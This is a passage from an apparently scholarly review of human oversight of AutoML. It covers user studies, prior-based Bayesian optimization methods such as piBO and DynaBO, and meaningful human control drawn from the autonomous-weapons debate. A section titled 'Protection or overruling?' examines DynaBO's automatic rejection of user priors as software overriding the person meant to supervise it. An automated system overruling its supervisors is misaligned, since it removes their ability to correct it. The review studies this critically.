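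Nine participants said they preferred familiar algorithms. Thornton and colleagues had built Auto-WEKA partly because people chose algorithms by reputation, and a tool that lets users narrow the search can allow them to do so again.

### AutoML at work

Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML at work for tasks such as credit scoring, fraud detection and predicting how patients respond to drugs. The interviewees spent about half their time preparing data, mostly by hand, and used AutoML mainly to train and tune models. On average, they rated it 4.1 out of 5 for saving time and 3.88 for producing better models.

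One participant's tool reported 94% accuracy for a model, but the participant got much lower accuracy when running the model elsewhere. The participant spent hours finding out how the model was built and eventually went back to building models by hand. Six of the 16 participants did the same for critical projects, where they had to justify how a model worked and why they had chosen it.

One researcher who used AutoML to detect brand logos distrusted the tool despite having plenty of information about it. They rated its visibility five out of five because it logged every run and let them inspect each network. But the networks had unusual connections that made their behaviour hard to predict, and the researcher felt they lacked the hands-on experience to "put your signature on the models".

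Xin and colleagues conclude that people need control, not just visibility, to reach the understanding on which trust depends. But the logo researcher could see the search and change it, and had already restricted the search space to save computing time, yet still couldn't predict what the resulting network would do. More logs or settings would not necessarily have helped.

A product manager at a large retailer, by contrast, could change every hyperparameter but didn't know in detail what some of them meant. When business colleagues wanted to know how the model reached a decision about a transaction, the manager had to go back and read the documentation for the algorithms.

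Some interventions did work. A biomedical researcher received a very complicated model for a regression problem, restricted the search to one simple kind of model and got better results. Like everything in these interviews, this is the participant's own account, but it shows how a person can improve a search by narrowing it.

### Speed against oversight

For *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) interviewed 29 data scientists, analysts and managers. Eight were using AutoML, ten were experimenting with it, and eleven knew about it but neither used it nor planned to. Participants made very little use of charts to oversee AutoML. The researchers had reason to hope charts would help, since they worked at Tableau, a company that makes data-visualization software.

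Participants had turned to AutoML to save time, but making good charts was slow. One said their industry was cutting out manual visualization steps, but still saw plenty of room for human involvement. Others worried about moving too fast. One compared making decisions with models that nobody understands to giving a child a loaded gun, and wanted to restrict AutoML to data scientists. That restriction would reduce the risk but exclude many of the people AutoML was supposed to help.

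Several participants distinguished between noticing a mistake and fixing it. One said that a person can often tell that a forecast is clearly wrong, while software may not. Another pointed out that some analysts wouldn't know what to do next, whereas a data scientist might. A warning is of limited use to an analyst who can't correct the model and has nobody to pass the problem to.

### Working around the tool

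*AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports the workarounds that 19 users turned to when AutoML tools gave them too little control.

One researcher used a commercial speech recognition service in a self-tracking app. The service often transcribed "7 to 9" as "729". She couldn't adjust the model, so she asked the people in her study to adapt to it by saying "7 to 9 in the morning".

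Another participant, who built systems for traditional industries, asked specialists what counted as a reasonable level of stock and wrote the answer into the objective. He called this the most valuable part of the work and said AutoML couldn't do it. A health organisation in Kenya was building its own AutoML platform because it needed support for Swahili.

Participants also found workarounds for missing information. Two tracked the search themselves, for example by checking learning curves, which show how a model's performance changes during training. Six made their own charts, often because clients couldn't understand the ones the tool produced.

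A software engineer in finance compared new credit scores with those from the company's previous model and became suspicious if they differed a lot. This can catch serious errors, but it only measures agreement with the old model, so it will miss mistakes that both models make and may flag a new model that corrects many of the old one's mistakes.

Privacy also limited what people could do. Thirteen of the 19 had serious concerns about it, and some uploaded only data without sensitive details such as gender. Leaving out such details protects people if the data leak, but without gender in the data, nobody can use them to check whether the model makes more mistakes for women than for men.

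Many of these workarounds changed the data or the objective before the search, or checked the model afterwards. ATMSeer's controls acted on the search while it was running, so they would have helped with few of them.

### What raises trust

In 2020, Drozdal and colleagues studied which information makes people trust AutoML and, according to Sun and colleagues, found that measures of a model's performance and visualizations were critical. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, as well as Xin and colleagues, point out that the participants were university students working on hypothetical tasks. The professionals Xin and colleagues interviewed, by contrast, had to answer for what their models did, which may explain why they were harder to convince.

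*XAutoML* (2022) presents a tool that displays both the search and the models it produces, and reports that using it significantly increased people's understanding and trust. But Lindauer and colleagues cite the same research as finding that users who knew little about machine learning tended to overestimate how well they understood a model. More trust is an improvement only if the model is good, and for these users a clearer display could make a poor model easier to accept.

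### Do different users need different controls?

Lindauer and colleagues' 2024 position paper brought these complaints together in a research programme called human-centered AutoML. They argue that developers have paid too little attention to how much users differ:

- Domain experts, such as biologists, want to tell the system their goals and what they know about the subject, and to understand the final model.
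- Data scientists want to stay in charge of the process while handing over repetitive work such as tuning.
- Machine-learning researchers nearly always need full control, and usually care more about how the settings affect performance than about any one model.

A bank employee may have to meet legal requirements for explaining decisions, so a system that offers everyone the same few options will suit some users badly. Lindauer and colleagues suggest building AutoML from modules that can be combined for each use, and letting experts state which settings they expect to work well. Later methods build these expectations into the search.

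In Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's interviews, participants reported that people with more technical expertise wanted to customise everything, while those with less preferred more automation. But *XAutoML* describes a survey of 16 data scientists, 11 domain experts and 9 AutoML researchers, which found that explanations often couldn't be clearly assigned to one group. Its developers therefore let everyone choose from a broad range of information instead of guessing what each group needed, but some participants felt overwhelmed.

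The right level of control may also depend less on a person's job than on the project. One machine-learning engineer in Xin and colleagues' study used AutoML for prototypes but not for the company's working systems. The engineer had the same expertise in both cases, but the consequences of a mistake differed. A system that set the level of control by job title would treat both cases the same.

Lindauer and colleagues also argue that combining human expertise with automation won't raise costs, but some people had already told Crisan and Fiore-Gartland that visualization slowed them down. The time required probably depends on where people step in. Writing a sensible stock level into the objective may take one conversation, while watching hundreds of trials can take all day.

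Some researchers want people to be less involved in that part. For *Visualization and Automation in Data Science*, Rogers, Anastacio and colleagues surveyed 11 researchers in 2024, five from visualization and six from automated data science. Respondents said that choosing and training models already involved people less than any other stage, and they wanted to reduce that involvement further. They still saw an important role for people in exploring data and communicating results. The sample is too small to represent the field, and none of the respondents answered as a user or a developer. But their answers fit the workarounds that Sun and colleagues found, in which people contributed most before and after the search.

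### Easier to use, but easier to understand?

Lindauer and colleagues hoped that language models would let people describe what they want in ordinary words instead of formulas and code. Yao, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management*, tested a system of this kind with 15 people, most of whom already knew Python. Each person built an image classifier and a text classifier, once by conversation and once by writing code for AutoGluon.

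| | Conversation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the image task | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Completed the text task | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Average time, image task | 8.5 minutes | 17.3 minutes |
| Average time, text task | 7.2 minutes | 15.8 minutes |

Conversation clearly made the tasks easier to finish. The classifiers were also more accurate, but the comparison was not entirely fair because the conversational system's default text model had already been trained on the collection of film-review sentences that the researchers used for the task.

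Yao and colleagues didn't test whether participants understood what they had built, which matters because the system didn't always do what users asked. One user wanted to deal with a very rare class by changing the training objective to focus on hard cases, but the system couldn't interpret the request. Another specified a rotation, a colour adjustment and added noise for the training images. The system applied the rotation but replaced the other two changes with a simpler standard procedure.

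A user who can't read code might never notice such a substitution. A lender with few defaults might also need to make the request about the rare class. So a conversational tool can accept any request a user can put into words without giving them control over the result.

*Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (Detjen, Finster and colleagues, 2026) tested participants' understanding. The 18 participants, mostly beginners with technical training, were asked to plan a model for predicting strokes. The data contained deliberate traps. One column recorded whether a patient was alive three months after a stroke, and it was filled in only for patients who had had one, so it revealed the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

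Participants first made a plan using any help they liked, including chatbots. They then revised it with mlguide, a tool that recommends methods for each step based on published evidence. Their average score for choosing and ordering the steps rose from 5.67 to 7.78, and more experienced participants improved more. Their answers to questions about specific methods, such as how to split the data or which measure of performance to use, did not improve significantly.

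Everyone used mlguide second, so some of the gain may have come from repeating the task. Participants' plans were better organised, but they did not become measurably better at the choices within those plans, which determine whether a validation score is meaningful.

The same people also built a model in a visual tool without writing code. They found the tool more enjoyable than a programming notebook, but no less work. Detjen and colleagues didn't test whether it improved the participants' understanding.

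Tools for people without technical training can also leave out controls that those users particularly need. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis in business administration, examined eight AutoML tools using hiring data. Most did not let users override fairness decisions or meaningfully adjust fairness settings. Few showed how a model's results differed between groups such as men and women, and most gave only final figures without explaining what had caused a bias.

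Narayanan worked through the tools as a non-expert might but recruited no users, so the thesis can't show how often people would get around these limits. But where a tool has no such setting, a personnel manager who discovers that a hiring model unfairly rejects more women may have no way to correct the model within the tool and can only refuse to use it.

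## 2022–2026: Telling the search where to look

ATMSeer's users could rule out an algorithm or narrow the range of a setting. Both changes exclude options entirely, so someone who limits a search to learning rates near 0.001 will never find out if 0.01 works better on their data. People often want to favor some values without excluding the rest. Many users of Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, know that its best learning rate is often near 0.001, so they would like to start there and look elsewhere if the results are poor.

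In *πBO*, Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to give such beliefs to Bayesian optimization. They cite a survey of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, in which manual search was the most common tuning method and Bayesian optimization accounted for less than 7% of tuning. One reason, they argue, is that Bayesian optimization ignores what practitioners know and spends early trials on settings they expect to fail. Deep-learning projects are usually limited to fewer than 50 full training runs, so those wasted trials leave few runs for more promising settings.

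### A belief that fades

The user expresses the belief as a prior, a probability distribution that is high where they expect the best settings to be. It has to be above zero everywhere, because any setting might turn out to be the best. πBO then multiplies the acquisition function by a power of the prior:

weighted value = α(λ) · π(λ)^(β/t)

Here α(λ) is the ordinary value of trying the settings λ, π(λ) is the prior, t is the trial number, and β reflects the user's confidence. With β = 10 and a prior value of 0.5, the factor is 0.5 at trial 10, about 0.93 at trial 100 and 0.99 at trial 1,000. The factor approaches 1 for all settings, so the search gradually becomes ordinary Bayesian optimization.

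The lender from the earlier example is again tuning the depth of a decision tree. A credit officer now expects shallow trees to do best and supplies the prior values below. In a real run, the expected improvements would change after every trial, but the table keeps them fixed to show the effect of fading alone.

| Depth | Expected improvement | Prior | Weighted value, trial 10 | Weighted value, trial 100 |
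|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.096 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.076 | 0.324 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.135 |

At trial 10, the officer's belief is strong enough to make the search try depth 5. By trial 100, the search would try depth 8, as it would have without that belief.

That is sensible if the officer was making a forecast, since a hundred results are better evidence than a hunch. But the officer may prefer shallow trees because the lender has to explain its decisions to applicants. That reason still holds at trial 100, even though the preference's influence on the search has faded. A requirement like this belongs in the search space or the objective.

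Fading also limits the damage from a bad prior. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that, for a class of smooth functions, the worst-case loss with a prior at trial t is at most (π_max / π_min)^(β/t) times the loss without one. The loss is the expected gap between the best result found and the true optimum, and π_max and π_min are the highest and lowest values of the prior. This guarantee is weak early in a search and tightens as the search continues. If the user's favourite settings have 1,000 times the prior value of their least favourite, and β is 10, the multiplier falls from 1,000 at trial 10 to about 2 at trial 100 and 1.07 at trial 1,000.

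In tests with deliberately wrong priors, πBO recovered to about the same performance as ordinary Bayesian optimization within 100 trials. With useful priors it could be much faster. On one image-classification task, it did better in four trials than ordinary Bayesian optimization did in 50, which Hvarfner and colleagues report as a 12.5-fold speedup. On a medical imaging task, the speedup was 2.5-fold. Both figures are based on validation results. The priors for these two tasks came from published defaults that other people had already tuned, so the speedups measure the value of a good default more than that of a user's own judgement.

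### Making a prior earn its influence

πBO's prior fades on a fixed schedule, whether it is helping or not. Mallik, Hvarfner and colleagues (2023), in *PriorBand*, tied its influence to the results instead. They started from Hyperband, which trains many candidates briefly and continues with the best. In an early test, drawing every candidate from the prior worked best when the prior was good, and ignoring the prior worked best when it was bad. Drawing half from each was fairly safe but never matched the better of the two.

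PriorBand therefore adds a third source of candidates, small changes to the best settings found so far. At the shortest training length, half the candidates are random and half come from the prior. If each level trains three times as long as the one before, the prior's share rises to 75% at the second level and 90% at the third. Once at least one candidate has had full training and the search has used up an initial budget, PriorBand splits that share between the prior and the third source, in proportion to how well each would have predicted the best results so far. If the third source would have predicted them three times as well as the prior, it gets three quarters of the share.

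A prior can come from sources other than the person running the search. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025) lists published papers and experience with similar models as common sources, and notes that researchers have also used language models to generate priors. If a user accepts a generated prior without looking at it, nothing in that "user prior" comes from the user.

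### Adding a belief during the run

With πBO and PriorBand, the user states a belief once, before seeing any results. That fits poorly with how people work. Lindauer and colleagues point out that even experienced data scientists go back to earlier stages once they understand a problem better.

Fehring, Wever and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*, let users add priors at any time. Their method, DynaBO, weights each possible trial by the sum of all the priors so far:

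weighted value = α(λ) · Σ πₘ(λ)^(β/(t − tₘ))

Here πₘ is the m-th prior and tₘ is the trial at which the user added it. Each prior's influence starts to fade when the user adds it, so one added five trials ago counts for more than one added at the start of the run.

Fehring and colleagues add the priors because multiplying them would favour only settings that every prior supports. If a user first suggests shallow trees and later, after seeing some results, suggests deep ones, multiplying would penalise both, while adding keeps both attractive. In their tests, adding did much better than multiplying when the priors were helpful and made no difference when they were misleading.

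DynaBO also checks each new prior before using it. It draws 500 combinations of settings from the prior and another 500 from around the best combination found so far. The surrogate model then estimates how promising each group is. DynaBO accepts the prior if

E_prior[ξ(λ)] − E_best[ξ(λ)] ≥ τ

The average promise of the user's region minus that of the region around the current best must be at least τ. Promise is defined as ξ(λ) = −(μ − κσ), where μ is the predicted error, σ is the uncertainty and κ sets the weight on uncertainty. Fehring and colleagues set τ to −0.15, so a prior can pass even if its region looks somewhat worse than the one around the current best.

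For example, let κ be 1, and suppose the surrogate predicts an error of 0.20 around the current best, with an uncertainty of 0.01. That region scores −0.19. A user suggests a region with a predicted error of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.05, which scores −0.25. The difference is −0.06, so DynaBO accepts the prior. A region with a predicted error of 0.45 and an uncertainty of 0.03 would score −0.42, and DynaBO would reject it. Unexplored regions have a high σ, which raises their score and makes DynaBO more likely to accept a prior that favors them.

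Fehring and colleagues recommend using the check as a warning that users can overrule. They also suggest choosing τ according to how much improvement the user thinks is still possible.

### Experts who had seen the answers

The tests covered four large neural networks, two for images and two for language, along with boosted trees on 119 datasets and smaller neural networks on 34. To save computing time, the tests used models fitted to earlier training results to predict how each combination of settings would perform.

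No people took part. For each task, Fehring and colleagues first ran 20 searches of 5,000 trials each, grouped the settings found into 100 clusters, and built four kinds of prior from the clusters. The table gives the average regret on the four large networks. Regret is the gap between a run's best result and the best result known from the earlier searches.

| Kind of prior | Where its centre came from | Regret, all priors accepted | Regret, with the check |
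|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | The best settings in a cluster that beat the current best | 0.0261 | 0.0270 |
| Advanced | Random settings from such a cluster | 0.0411 | 0.0443 |
| Local | Random settings from the best of the ten clusters nearest the current best | 0.0589 | 0.0565 |
| Deceptive | The worst settings in one of the five worst clusters | 0.1027 | 0.0768 |

The check cut the regret from deceptive priors by a quarter. Its effects on the other three kinds of prior were small enough to be due to chance. It worked less well on one of the language models, where it often let deceptive priors through, possibly because good and bad settings lay closer together for that model.

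DynaBO generally beat πBO, with several exceptions. On two of the large networks, πBO led until DynaBO received its second prior, because the check had been too strict with the first. On another, local priors made both methods worse. DynaBO also received several priors per run and πBO only one, so when the priors were helpful, part of DynaBO's lead came from having more of them.

The larger problem is that these priors may not represent what real users know. The simulated expert draws on 100,000 earlier trials of the same task, which no real user has. The deceptive priors are consistently terrible, while a real user is more likely to be right about one setting and wrong about another. Fehring and colleagues acknowledge that their priors are artificial, as were those in the earlier work. The experiments show that DynaBO can benefit from good priors and withstand bad ones, but they can't show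 which kind people would supply.

### What the theorems promise

Fehring and colleagues also prove three results about DynaBO. The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- Performance varies smoothly with the settings, in a way that a Gaussian process can describe. A Gaussian process is a common surrogate model that predicts a bell curve of possible results for each combination of settings.
- The user supplies a finite number of priors, each continuous and above zero everywhere.
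- The influence of every prior fades towards nothing.
- The search always picks the settings with the best optimistic prediction, a rule called the upper confidence bound.

Under these assumptions, the best result found converges to the true optimum with probability one, whatever the priors. This implies the second theorem, that the difference in regret between DynaBO and the same search without priors shrinks to zero, even if the priors were misleading.

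The third theorem concerns speed. If the priors keep at least a share 1 − δ of the trials inside a small region, the total regret over T trials is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on how much there is to learn about the small region, which is less than for the whole search space. The second, δTB, covers the trials that fall outside the region, where B is the largest possible regret in a single trial. Fehring and colleagues say that the theorem holds even if the region misses the optimum, but this can't be true in general. Every trial inside such a region would fall short by at least the gap between the region's best settings and the true best, and these losses would add up, so the theorem is a convincing argument for speed only when the user is roughly right.

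The main experiments don't satisfy the assumptions either, since they used random forests as the surrogate and expected improvement as the acquisition function. The choice of surrogate mattered in runs of 500 trials with deceptive priors, where searches with a Gaussian process recovered without the check but those with random forests needed it.

According to the formulas, a prior gives users control over the order in which the search tries things, but not over its objective. In the limit, it therefore affects how quickly the search finds the optimum but not what counts as optimal. None of these experiments tested this implication directly. A lender whose objective treats a missed default and a wrongly refused borrower as equally bad will end up with the best model by that standard, however many priors its credit officers supply.

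Real searches stop long before the limit. With 50 trials, a prior can easily determine which of two good regions the search explores, and so which model the lender gets. The prior may matter even in a very long search. The theorems are about the best model's score, and several models can have nearly the same score but make different predictions for individual applicants. A prior can determine which of them the search finds first.

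### Vetoes, choices and preferences

Other researchers have tried forms of input that don't require a probability distribution.

| What the person does | What the search learns from it | What happens to the person's influence | Can it change the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a prior | Where good settings may be | It fades | No |
| Accepts or rejects a proposed trial | Which trials the person thinks are worthwhile | The search asks less and less often | No |
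| Picks one of two proposed trials | Which settings the person thinks are better | The two proposals become alike | No |
| Picks between sets of trade-offs | What to optimise | It lasts for the whole search | Yes, among the objectives on offer |

The simplest is a veto. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes letting an expert override or reject the proposed trial, either every time or only when the surrogate is very uncertain. An expert who can reject any proposal can keep the search out of a region for any reason, even one unrelated to the score.

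*Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that asks the expert fewer questions and gives them less power. Its algorithm learns to predict what the expert would reject. In each round it generates two candidates, one from ordinary Bayesian optimization and one that also reflects the expert's predicted opinion. It chooses the second if that candidate could still be the best and testing it would improve the surrogate enough. Otherwise, it tests the first without asking the expert. When it chooses the second, it asks the expert only if it can't predict the answer confidently, and if the expert rejects the candidate, it looks for another.

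Xu and colleagues prove that bad advice can't worsen the rate at which the search converges, and that the algorithm consults the expert less and less often. The second result saves the expert's time, as they point out, but it also means that a prediction gradually replaces the person. They treat the expert's opinion as information that may be wrong, so it never binds the search. The algorithm might therefore choose a mixture that a chemist has rejected as dangerous to handle. In a laboratory, someone would presumably refuse to make it, but a search over model settings has no such final check unless somebody adds one.

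Their tests with four lithium-ion battery experts show why they were cautious. For two familiar types of electrolyte, the liquid or other material that carries charge through a battery, the experts' advice made the search faster. For two new types of material, the experts' own choices were worse than random. The algorithm then performed about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimization, while two methods that relied more on the experts' advice had trouble converging. Each expert had labelled 50 random mixtures per task beforehand, and during the searches a model of those answers supplied the advice in their place.

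In *Looping in the Human*, Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023) let the person choose between two proposed trials, one from ordinary Bayesian optimization and one adjusted to the person's earlier choices. The program showed how much each ingredient contributed to each proposal and, after the experiment, estimated how likely it was that the person had chosen correctly. Four battery researchers tried it, and the explanations made their choices more accurate and the search faster. One participant relied heavily on the algorithm's suggestions at first, while another always trusted their own preference, even after the surrogate model had improved.

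Adachi and colleagues also prove a "no-harm" result, again by fading out the person's preferences. As the preferences fade, the two proposals converge, so late in a long search the person still chooses in every round, but between two nearly identical experiments. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) reuses this design and states that "no-harm" refers to behaviour in the long run; the battery tests stopped after 40 trials.

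*Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues, 2023) used people's choices to set the search's goal. It considered searches with two objectives, accuracy and low energy use. No single model is best at both, so the training algorithm returns a Pareto front, a set of models in which doing better on one objective means doing worse on the other. Different settings produce different fronts, and the search needs a score to rank them. Several standard scores exist, but few users would know which one matches what they want.

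Their method works in three steps:

1. It tries a small number of random settings and records the front that each one produces.
2. It shows the user pairs of fronts and asks which they prefer. Eight fronts make 28 pairs. From the answers it learns a formula that scores any front.
3. It runs an ordinary search with that formula as the objective.

For a user who wants a front that covers a wide range of trade-offs, the learned formula reached 0.61 on the standard measure of spread, where higher is better. A user who knew to choose that measure would have got 0.65, and one who mistakenly chose a measure of even spacing would have got 0.19. However, these users were simulated and answered according to one of the standard scores. Real people may contradict themselves or change their minds once they see what is possible.

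This input doesn't fade as a prior does, and a longer search follows it more closely. A lender could use the same approach to compare sets of models that trade off missed defaults against wrongly refused borrowers. Its credit officers would then influence what counts as a good model without having to assign a weight to either mistake, though someone else would have chosen the two objectives. Giovanelli and colleagues say the method is limited in practice to two objectives, because fronts with more are hard to compare by eye.

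### Protection or overruling?

Fehring and colleagues present DynaBO's check on new priors as protection from human error, and there is good reason to want such protection. Deceptive priors did much more damage without the check. The battery experts, though highly qualified, did worse than chance on unfamiliar materials and couldn't have known in advance that they would.

The check can also be seen as software overriding the person who is supposed to supervise it. Ankerst, Ester and Kriegel had built their tree-drawing program on the principle that the user always has the final decision, which an automatic rejection violates. The check tests the user's belief against the surrogate's predictions, but the user has most to contribute where those predictions are wrong. The allowance for uncertainty helps in regions with few trials, but not where a wrong prediction has low uncertainty.

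The check also measures a suggestion's promise only by the objective. If a credit officer suggests shallow trees because they are easier to explain, and the surrogate expects them to score badly, the check does not distinguish the suggestion from a misleading prior.

I think the first view is fair only if users can overrule the check, as Fehring and colleagues recommend. A warning that a region looks poor is useful to someone who was making a forecast, and someone who chose the region for another reason can ignore it. But the experiments applied every rejection automatically, so there is no evidence on how well people would handle the warnings. The two battery researchers suggest that some would accept every warning and others none.

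Overruling the check also has only a temporary effect, because the prior starts to fade as soon as the search accepts it. A user who still disagrees fifty trials later has to add the prior again.

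## 2013–2026: Meaningful human control in philosophy and law

DynaBO's developers recommend letting users overrule a search, which is one idea of what human control requires. A fuller account came from the debate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and diplomats needed a way to distinguish real control over these weapons from nominal control. Philosophers and lawmakers have since taken up the same problem for cars, hiring and credit.

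### Control over each attack

In 2013 the British government promised Parliament that humans would always control the operation of its weapons. Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, found the promise too vague. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) contrasts the promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence document, according to which an aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without a person's approval, if its controlling system properly assessed the legal requirements. A government can hold both positions, because somebody always sets the limits of a mission and the government can call that human control.

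Article 36 answered that setting limits was clearly not enough, and asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The people planning an attack would need adequate information about the area, the reason for suggesting each target and the likely effects. An operator would have to take a positive action to launch the attack, and those responsible would be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later wrote that control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

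Some weapons already fire automatically, such as anti-missile systems on ships. The legal case for them is that the operator understands what the sensors respond to and limits where and how long the weapons run. Someone who sets a search space and a budget for an AutoML tool and then leaves it to run has similar control. Article 36 complained that the British document gave no guidance on how tight a weapon's limits had to be.

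The phrase spread quickly, often without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that the shortened phrase could mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack, and urged people to say which they meant. Control over a credit model could likewise mean control over each loan decision, the finished model or the search that produced it.

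### Would a different reason have led to a different model?

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define meaningful human control, starting from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help an injured stranger but still stay indoors, because their reasons don't control what they do.

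Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, and apply both requirements to it. The first, which they call tracking, requires a system under meaningful human control to respond to the facts and human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.

"Respond" has a precise sense here, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A thermometer tracks the temperature because the mercury would have stood higher if the room had been warmer. Similarly, a system responds to, or tracks, a reason if it would have behaved differently, in the appropriate way, if the reason had been different. So it isn't enough that the system happens to do what people want.

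Their example from machine learning is a classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. It had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. To track the animals themselves, it would have to meet three conditions:

1. Shown a wolf, it answers "wolf".
2. Had it seen a husky instead, in snow or on grass, it would not have answered "wolf".
3. Had it seen a wolf in quite different surroundings, it would still have answered "wolf".

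The snow detector meets only the first. An automated search might not catch the fault. If the validation photographs came from the same collection, the snow detector would score very well on them, so the search would probably keep it.

The condition requires a system to track people's reasons as well as the facts. This is easy to test with Tiwari's credit model, described earlier. On the 2018 loans, the model missed 3,118 defaults and wrongly flagged 16,342 good borrowers, while approving everyone would have meant 8,867 defaults. Suppose a search had to choose between using the model and approving everyone, counting each wrongly refused borrower as one unit of loss.

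| Cost of a missed default | Total cost of approving everyone | Total cost of using the model | The search picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 17,734 | 22,578 | Approving everyone |
| 5 units | 44,335 | 31,932 | The model |

A search with this objective tracks the lender's view of what a missed default costs, since a different view leads to a different choice. A search for accuracy would lead to approving everyone in both cases, so it doesn't track that view, even when its result happens to suit the lender.

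The definition requires the reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose they must be. They may belong to a designer or a legislator rather than the operator. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have a self-driving car follow the public rules of traffic, possibly instead of the driver's own interpretation of them. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also treats such indirect control as common and adds that tracking is not value neutral. Somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant. A lender, its regulator and a rejected applicant may well disagree about that, and the definition can't resolve their disagreement.

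### Someone who understands and answers for it

The other condition is tracing. A drunk driver may be in no state to avoid an accident, but is still responsible for it, because the driver chose to drink while knowing what could follow. In the same way, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that nobody may be in a position to intervene when an automated system acts, provided that its behaviour traces back to a person with a proper understanding of it. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must:

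- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects

The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does, even though everyone means well. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

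This could easily happen with AutoML. A data scientist knows that the best validation score among several hundred candidates is probably too high, but thinks the credit committee makes the decision. The committee accepts that role but believes the score. Adding more people wouldn't help unless one of them both understood the score and expected to answer for the model.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users also have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and later can't avoid a collision may be responsible for skipping it. But pilots rely on engineers and inspectors, so designers have a duty not to make the check impossible or unduly difficult. An AutoML tool that hides how many models it tried would make it hard for a lender to judge the score of the model it selected.

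Tracing also bears on an old dispute about weapons. Some critics hold that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think that commanders keep sufficient control if they plan the operation properly and choose the right circumstances for the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require a last-moment decision. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander would have to weigh many technical questions, including how well the software resists tampering, and might not understand the system well enough to do so.

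### Approving every step, or deciding once

Counting how often a person intervened doesn't show whether either condition is met. For example, an employee might have to approve each of 200 trials before a search can continue. The screen shows the proposed settings and the best score so far, but the employee doesn't know what the settings mean or what the model is for, and always clicks "approve". The log would contain 200 human approvals, yet the process would fail both conditions with respect to this employee. The search would have ended with the same model whatever the employee cared about, and the employee doesn't understand the model well enough to answer for it.

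Suppose a credit manager spends one afternoon with the data scientists before the search. She sets the cost of a missed default, removes a variable she considers unfair to applicants, and does not intervene during the search. Her log has only two entries, but the final model depends on both, so the search largely tracks her reasons.

It tracks only the reasons she managed to express, and a preference she enters as a fading prior may lose its influence during a long search. The facts can also change, so a cost that was right in a good year may be wrong in a recession, and the search won't detect the change. She satisfies the tracing condition only if she understands what the finished model can do, and setting its objective isn't enough for that.

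A system can also follow an instruction perfectly and miss its purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a success of proximal tracking, which concerns the reasons closest to the action, and a failure of distal tracking, which concerns the aims further behind it. This happened to the engineers mentioned earlier, whose objective turned out to reward predicting obvious clicks. Their search followed the objective, and only someone who remembered why they wanted a recommendation model could see that the objective was wrong.

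### Bad reasons and good ones

Philosophers disagree about which reasons a system has to track. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the account has an ambiguity that must be resolved before designers can use it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes one dispute, over whether the system should track motivating reasons, which move a person to act, or normative reasons, which actually count in favour of an action.

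The difference matters in a case Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, where a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. In their view the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame. If only normative reasons count, the weapon fails the tracking condition, because it doesn't respond to the reasons against an unlawful attack.

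Each reading has a drawback. On the motivating-reasons reading, a lender that deliberately builds a model to exploit desperate borrowers has it under meaningful human control, which sounds wrong to many people. On the normative-reasons reading, people must agree on what is right before they can say whether a model is under control, and "meaningful human control" comes to mean nearly the same as "good". The first reading seems more useful here because it distinguishes whether anyone was in control from whether they used that control well, which regulators need to ask separately. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that meaningful human control is necessary for a good system but doesn't guarantee one.

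### Four properties for designers

The two conditions are abstract, and an engineer can't build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) therefore propose four properties that a team can work on. Their example is an employer who uses software to score job applicants' video interviews. The right-hand column applies the properties to a credit model.

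| Property | For a lender using AutoML |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain, defined by what it ought to do as well as what it can do, and stays within it | The lender writes down which loans the model may assess and which grounds for refusal are unacceptable |
| People and software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits | "Default" in the data means what the credit officers mean by it |
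| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | Whoever answers for the model can change or refuse it, and knows enough to do so |
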